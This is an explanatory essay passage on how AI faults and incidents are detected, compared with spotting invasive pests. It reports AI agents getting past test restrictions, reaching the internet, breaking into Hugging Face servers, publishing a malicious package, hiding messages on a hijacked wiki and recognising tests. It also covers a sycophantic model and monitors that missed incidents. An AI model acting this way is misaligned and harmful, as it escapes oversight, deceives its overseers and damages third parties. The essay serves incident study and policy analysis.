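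VentureBeat (2025) reports that widespread complaints preceded the rollback. OpenAI's account does not separate what staff noticed from what users told them, so it is unclear who noticed first. Either way, three days is fast. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. With that many users, a change in the model's general manner is very likely to be noticed without anyone looking for it.

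The checks before release had missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

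The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, and a less independent check than the expert testers, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just started using as a reward in training. A test that counts approval will tend to favour a model that has learned to win approval, however many users take part.

### Three faults in Claude's answers

A fault that affects few conversations is much harder to notice. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, dates the first of several faults to 5 August 2025. That fault degraded a small percentage of answers from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and affected more of them from 29 August. A second fault began on 26 August. Anthropic started investigating in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began, and had identified the causes and put fixes in place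 by 12 September.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three separate faults. The system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Users had been complaining since August, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the faults and, according to The Decoder, admitted that it took too long to notice the problems internally.

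A fault like this can go unnoticed because some answers are poor even without it. Suppose 5% of answers are poor on an ordinary day, and a fault raises that to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a company would have to grade about 8,000 answers from before the fault and 8,000 from after it. A single user cannot do this, and most complaints would be about the ordinary 5%. Anthropic opened its investigation within about nine days of the first fault getting worse, so the complaints may have become convincing only once the problem had grown. The ash borer went unrecognised in Detroit for a similar reason.

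### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI had an early warning and failed to use it. The company was training and testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended many of them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which the agents came to use as a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet.

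An internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May. But when the agents' heavy use knocked out the software store on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed the security holes they had found, rebuilt the store and let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

On 11 July AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week. Its security system uses a language model to sort alerts, and several weak signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly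 attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model the agents used.

OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. That was 69 days after the first note and about eight weeks after the internal team's sighting. OpenAI (2026) says in its first statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had already published its notice, which probably made the connection easier to see.

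The alert came late partly because OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block risky hacking requests in its released products, since it wanted to measure the models' full ability. A more basic reason is that news of the May sighting never reached the people who needed it in July. Hawke's Bay similarly lost two years when nobody noticed its DNA evidence of Senegal tea.

Hugging Face then tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events for the diagnosis, but the commercial models it tried first unexpectedly blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used a model running on its own computers.

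### Anthropic's search of old test records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest from April.

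The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review.

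The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff came across the relevant records in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages, according to its September 2026 assessment. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

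This search resembled a delimiting survey, and finding all four known cases is a useful but small test of its sensitivity. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search, so it may be less sensitive to other kinds of incidents.

Several checks could have exposed the problem earlier. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time or had properly tested whether the exercises were cut off from the internet. Audits before the models' release found no sign of misbehaviour this severe, partly because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

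Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the records. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed everything was part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

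Other disclosures followed quickly. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own tests of Mythos 5. Some of the incidents were months old, so the timing of the reports mostly reflects when people started looking. Similarly, naturalists' platforms are better at recording a species that people have already reported in a neighbouring country.

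### Detection and delay in each case

| Problem | Began | Who noticed, and how | Delay | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI staff and users, from early use | 3 days | Automated tests and an A/B test |
| First fault in Claude's answers | 5 August 2025 | Users, from poor answers | About 4 weeks until Anthropic opened an investigation | Anthropic's internal monitoring |
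| OpenAI agents evading their restrictions | 12 May 2026 | An internal team in late May, then a security alert on 19 July | About 2 weeks to the first sighting, 10 weeks to the link with Hugging Face | The response to the July outage |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | The victim, from AI-sorted security alerts | 2 to 5 days | OpenAI's monitoring of its tests |
| Three Anthropic test incidents | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, from a search of old records | Up to nearly 4 months | Pre-release audits, and two of the victims |
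| Fourth Anthropic test incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | About 7 months | The same audits, and the July search |

### Counts of who notices first

These cases are few, and their details are known only because someone chose to publish them, so they cannot show what share of AI problems users, companies or outsiders notice first. No reliable count exists for the industry as a whole.

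*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incident records at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in services that generate text or other content, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

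*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites the 38.3% as a sign of gaps in automated monitoring. That seems fair for the period, but the figure does not measure how often the public notices a problem first, because the "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

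Most of the incidents also differed from the cases above. Among the severe ones the researchers examined in detail, 85.5% involved slow or failing services or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output. Users often found and reported the bad output, so people probably detect more than 38.3% of problems of that kind.

Human reports were false alarms less often than reports from monitors (6.6% against 11.0%), whereas nearly all calls to pest hotlines are wrong. But the Microsoft figures cover only reports that became incident tickets, so they may leave out many mistaken complaints that staff dismissed earlier.

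A second, much weaker figure comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which classified 53% of 36 public incidents as "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. In one example, an Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved passenger he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal held it liable.

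Bajaj chose the incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' published accounts. Court cases begin with a complaint, so this choice favours problems that came to light through complaints. One category of failure is also silent by definition. The paper includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an AI failure, although it was conventional software. Even if the sample were sound, the 53% would not show who noticed first, because "silent" does not distinguish auditors from customers.

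### What news-based databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents are much larger, but the classification schemes that Sidhu and colleagues review sort incidents by cause or harm, not by who noticed them. The databases also depend heavily on news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares three of the main ones, with 1,200, 1,478 and 7,027 entries, and all three draw on the news media.

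*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise AI as the cause. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant.

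The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose a dramatic accident has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a slow, hidden harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the accidents would enter the database, but fewer than 2% of the hidden harms. Even if the two were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many accidents as hidden harms. As an example of a harm that would probably never appear, Mengesha and colleagues give a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

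The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its submissions, most of them after reading about an incident in the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the articles are almost all in English, and that one prolific volunteer often supplies many of the reports on an incident. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how many people noticed a problem or cared about it.

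The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI to extract incidents from the news. Its monitor listed 9,218 incidents, but it can list the same event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had responded badly to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matches, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

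They also estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only six of those 12 described individual cases. The estimates are probably too high, because they apply OpenAI's results from especially difficult conversations to all conversations on the subject, and to other companies' chatbots. But even if they were a hundred times too high, the database would individually describe fewer than one case in 6,000.

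The number of entries rose sixfold between the two years, while the number of conversations tripled and, on the same estimates, the share of these conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%. The rise in entries therefore does not by itself show that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

Company size and fame also affect which problems are noticed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news reports favour emotional stories and serious harm over technical incidents, such as a model deceiving its user without anyone getting hurt.

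The databases are also a poor source for measuring delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that they typically record the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event. Anthropic's fourth incident, for example, would be dated late summer 2026 instead of January.

Developers have better data on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse records that stay inside a company. Chen and Yan could count detections at Microsoft because they did the work as interns there.

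## What early detection in deployed AI would need

The tools for finding new species have rough counterparts in AI. Sampling water for DNA resembles searching the logs of millions of conversations for signs of a fault. Sentinel trees resemble a fixed set of test tasks run on a live system every day. Public reports resemble complaints from users, disclosures by outside researchers and warnings from a company's own staff. The hard parts are finding faults that affect very few conversations and letting anyone outside the company see the evidence.

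### Searching usage logs

The best-documented tool for searching logs is Anthropic's, which the company called Clio in 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the person wanted, leaving out identifying details.
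2. Software groups similar answers.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or users.
4. Another model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each remaining group.
5. A further model checks the summaries for private information.

Like metabarcoding, this can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, reports that the tool exposed automated spam generation across several accounts. The paper also recommends using it when unfamiliar problems are more likely, such as after the release of new capabilities or before a major election.

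Usage data is normally visible only to the company that holds it. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number of conversations in each group.

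The pilot was not designed to find rare faults and would have been poor at finding them. A sample of 250,000 conversations has only a 22% chance of including even one with a fault that affects one in a million. Even if it did include one, the system would drop that conversation because its group was too small. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a fault would have to affect about one conversation in 5,000 to appear in the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which would hide more faults.

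The pilot also left out all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Many of these customers are businesses, including some that build their own products on Claude, so a fault that occurred only in those products would not have appeared in the pilot's data.

False alarms are a problem too. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation and "nothing" is not an allowed answer, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. According to the appendix, the group descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because the instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because a badly worded question had probably made them misleading. Such errors are hard to catch because researchers using the tool cannot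 read the underlying conversations.

### The arithmetic of a one-in-a-million fault

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rare combination of drugs in one of every million conversations. A reviewer who reads 10,000 conversations at random has a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to read about three million to have a 95% chance.

An automated filter does much better. Suppose ten million conversations include ten with the fault, and the filter flags 90% of those (its recall, or sensitivity) and 0.1% of all the others. It would find nine real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. As with DNA tests at remote lakes, most positives would be false because real cases are so rare. Running the flagged conversations through a second, independent filter with the same error rates would leave about eight real cases and ten false alarms. The table also shows how long people would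 need to check the results, at five minutes per conversation.

| Method | Real cases found | Other conversations read | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 at random | 0.01 on average | 10,000 | 833 hours |
| One filter | 9 | 10,000 | 834 hours |
| Two independent filters | 8 | 10 | 1.5 hours |
| Two filters that share a tenth of their false alarms | 8 | 1,009 | 85 hours |

A service with ten million conversations a day would need about 100 full-time reviewers to check every alert from the single filter. But early detection requires only one confirmed case. A random sample of 1,000 alerts would take 83 hours to read and have a 61% chance of including a real case, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 conversations taken straight from the log.

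Real filters are rarely independent. Both are likely to be language models trained on much the same text, and the same team may have written their instructions and tested them on the same examples. Both could mistake a short story about a poisoning for a request for poison. The last row of the table shows how much work a modest overlap of this kind adds. Shared misses are worse because they don't show up in the results. If the designers never imagined the fault, both filters could miss all ten cases.

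Two filters are less likely to miss the same incident if they use different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's two-stage search of its test records combined a simple scan for web addresses with a review by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier, smaller search missed an incident because it left out a set of records in which Claude also had internet access, so even a perfect filter would not have found it.

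A developer can measure a filter's recall only on cases it already knows about. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then tried it on examples that staff had found by hand. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound, which is sensible. If a filter catches 18 of 20 known cases, its true recall could be from about 68% to 99%, and cases found by hand are probably easier to spot than those people missed.

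### Test tasks and decoy accounts

The counterpart of a sentinel hive is a fixed set of tasks that a tester sends to the live system at regular intervals, comparing each answer with earlier ones. The tester can use decoy accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, so that the tests take the same route as real requests. Anyone can do this for the price of a subscription, so people outside the company running the system can collect their own results. Developers and government institutes already test models heavily before release, but some faults arise afterwards in the servers or settings, as happened with Claude in August 2025.

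Fixed tasks are good for detecting changes that affect many answers. If the tasks are easy, testers can detect a small rise in poor answers with far less grading than ordinary conversations need. For example, if the system normally gets 1% of the tasks wrong, testers would need about 2,300 answers from before a change and 2,300 from after it to detect a rise to 2%. They have to send the tasks from different regions and through different products, because a fault may affect only some servers.

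Fixed tasks are nearly useless for detecting rare faults. A tester who sent 1,000 tasks a day would see a one-in-a-million fault about once every 2.7 years, even if every task could trigger it. Fixed tasks also become less useful if they leak into training data, since a model may learn the answers. Testers therefore need to keep spare tasks secret and should replace some tasks regularly.

A more serious weakness is that models can recognise tests. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody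 can tell how much better or worse the model would behave with real users.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

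Testers could make test tasks harder for a model to recognize by reusing real requests from people who agree to it and placing them within long, ordinary sessions. Recognition matters much less when the fault is in a server or software, which handles test and real requests alike. Test tasks are therefore better evidence of whether a service is working properly than of how a model behaves when it appears to be unobserved.

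### Reports from users, researchers and staff

Most chatbots let users rate an answer or send a complaint. The company sees these reports, but users usually can't see whether others have reported the same thing. A rare fault is unlikely to be detected this way. In the invented pest example, each person living near a new pest had a 1.1% chance of making a confirmed report. If ten people encounter a fault and each has the same chance of making a confirmed report, the chance of at least one such report is only about 10%. New Zealand has one national hotline for every kind of pest, but a complaint to one AI company doesn't normally reach another whose model has the same fault.

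Outside researchers are more likely to recognise a fault because many of them are looking for one. In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly report it privately to the company and publish it after the company has had time to fix it. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that published proposals for reporting systems conflict in their designs and aims, and that nobody had properly analysed which design suits which purpose.

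Outside researchers can usually see only public traces and the answers they get from their own accounts, but these are sometimes enough to detect a problem. In 2026, some discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that none of the monitoring in place had caught this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

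Employees can see far more than either group, but they may lose their jobs for reporting a problem. The main protections in SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in 2025, cover only employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The restriction is a mistake if the aim is early detection. In the Australian count of forest pests, the largest group of finders was researchers who came across a pest while working on something else. An engineer who notices odd behaviour while fixing a server is in much the same position.

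Staff also need more than protection from retaliation, because their warnings may never reach the people who need them, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. Each company needs a named person who reads every warning and can stop a test or a release.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws covering incident reporting. The table sets out the EU and Californian duties.

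| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay. A code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the gravest cases |
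| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the European Commission has published a template for Article 55 reports and does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

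Article 73 is meant for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The deadlines in the table come from *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide, which adds that a company may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The article probably applies to few systems yet. The EU gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A related duty, to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, now begins on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

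Both European duties are easiest to apply after somebody has suffered harm. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable damage, as on the German wiki. Article 55 also applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use that break-in to argue for stronger requirements to share information. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that EU law required it to be reported but may not require the same for future incidents. The duty to report may have applied because one of the two models the agents used had been released. If so, an identical break-in by an unreleased model alone might have gone unreported.

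SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk is materially higher. The faults in Claude's answers would plainly not qualify, and it is doubtful whether the Hugging Face break-in would.

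The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The channel is a weak version of a pest hotline. Few people outside a company could tell that a model had deceived its developer, and the faults they are most likely to notice fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A channel that accepted any suspected fault, and passed it on to the developer and to others with similar models, would be much more useful for early detection. It would also receive many mistaken reports, so it would need triage that takes little work, like that of the hornet campaigns.

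Regulators still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. An open letter to EU leaders that month complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

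California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not yet law. The state has already passed two laws that could supply independent checkers, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and one that creates a register of AI auditors.

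### Where the comparison with pests fails

A new species usually starts in one place and takes time to spread, so searchers have a chance to find it while it is still rare. A fault in an AI model can reach every user on the day of an update, because every copy of the model is the same. Companies can limit a fault's initial reach by giving a new version to 1% of users first. If the service handles ten million conversations a day, that group has 100,000 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear about ten times a day in that group, but a one-in-a-million fault would appear only about once every ten days.

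The response is also much easier because all copies of a model are identical. An operator can replace a model everywhere within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, so eradication is possible even after late detection, which is often not true of a pest. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, and a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

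The other main advantage is that an AI operator can keep a record of every conversation, while pest surveyors have to reconstruct an invasion from tree rings and old specimens. Once staff know what a fault looks like, they can find out when it began and whom it affected with one search, which would take a biosecurity agency months of delimitation. This works only if the records still exist and the search covers all of them. If a business runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no log of those conversations.

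Some harms can't be found by checking records one at a time. If a credit-scoring model unfairly penalises certain postcodes, each refusal looks reasonable, and the people refused have no way to compare their results. Finding the fault requires comparing groups, for example by submitting applications that differ only in the postcode. If the model approves 50% of one group and 48% of the other, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires nearly 10,000 applications from each group.

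The largest difference is who controls the evidence. Anyone can find a beetle and take it to a university, but usually only the user and the operator can see a conversation with a chatbot. Even invited reviewers depend on the operator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects later reviews to have different terms. But readers can't learn much from a lack of bad news if the operator could have blocked it.

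### The case for wider monitoring and the case for privacy

The main argument for wider monitoring is that finding rare, serious faults requires examining a very large number of conversations. Such faults matter more when people use AI for consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In the Anthropic pilot, the Stanford group found that people delegated such work in more than half of the conversations. Business accounts may need monitoring even more, since their agents can act on real systems. If only the operator can examine conversations, the public has to trust a company that has an interest in finding no faults.

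The same facts support the case for privacy. The Stanford group found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial matters, which they might not discuss with anyone else. Under the single filter described above, staff would read about 1,100 innocent conversations for every real fault they found. Users who know that strangers may read their conversations might stop asking for help when they most need it. If a company keeps every record, hackers could also steal them, and police or courts could demand them.

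Automated summaries remove most of the need for people to read chats, but they can leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. They found that an attacker who planted chats and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases. Adding another AI model to check for leaks did not reliably stop this. They argue that such systems need mathematical guarantees of privacy.

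Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an attacker who plants chats. They are right, but sampling does offer protection. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the victim's chat has a one in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 50 into the sample. A search for rare faults would need to read every conversation, so it would lose this protection if it published summaries in the same way.

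Formal privacy guarantees do not remove the conflict, because a method that reliably hides whether any one person's conversation is in the data will also hide a fault that has affected only one person. Companies can reduce the conflict by separating fault detection from outside research. Automated filters could scan every conversation and send only those flagged by two different filters to a few trained reviewers, who would then read roughly one false alarm for each real case. Outside researchers could continue to see only data on large groups, while independent auditors with a legal duty of confidentiality checked the filters, the alerts and the company's response to them.

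The privacy objection is weakest for a company's internal tests, because those records need not contain any customer's conversations. Keeping them for years and letting outside investigators search them would therefore reduce the public's privacy only slightly. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in such records about seven months later, and could not have done so if it had deleted them after six months.
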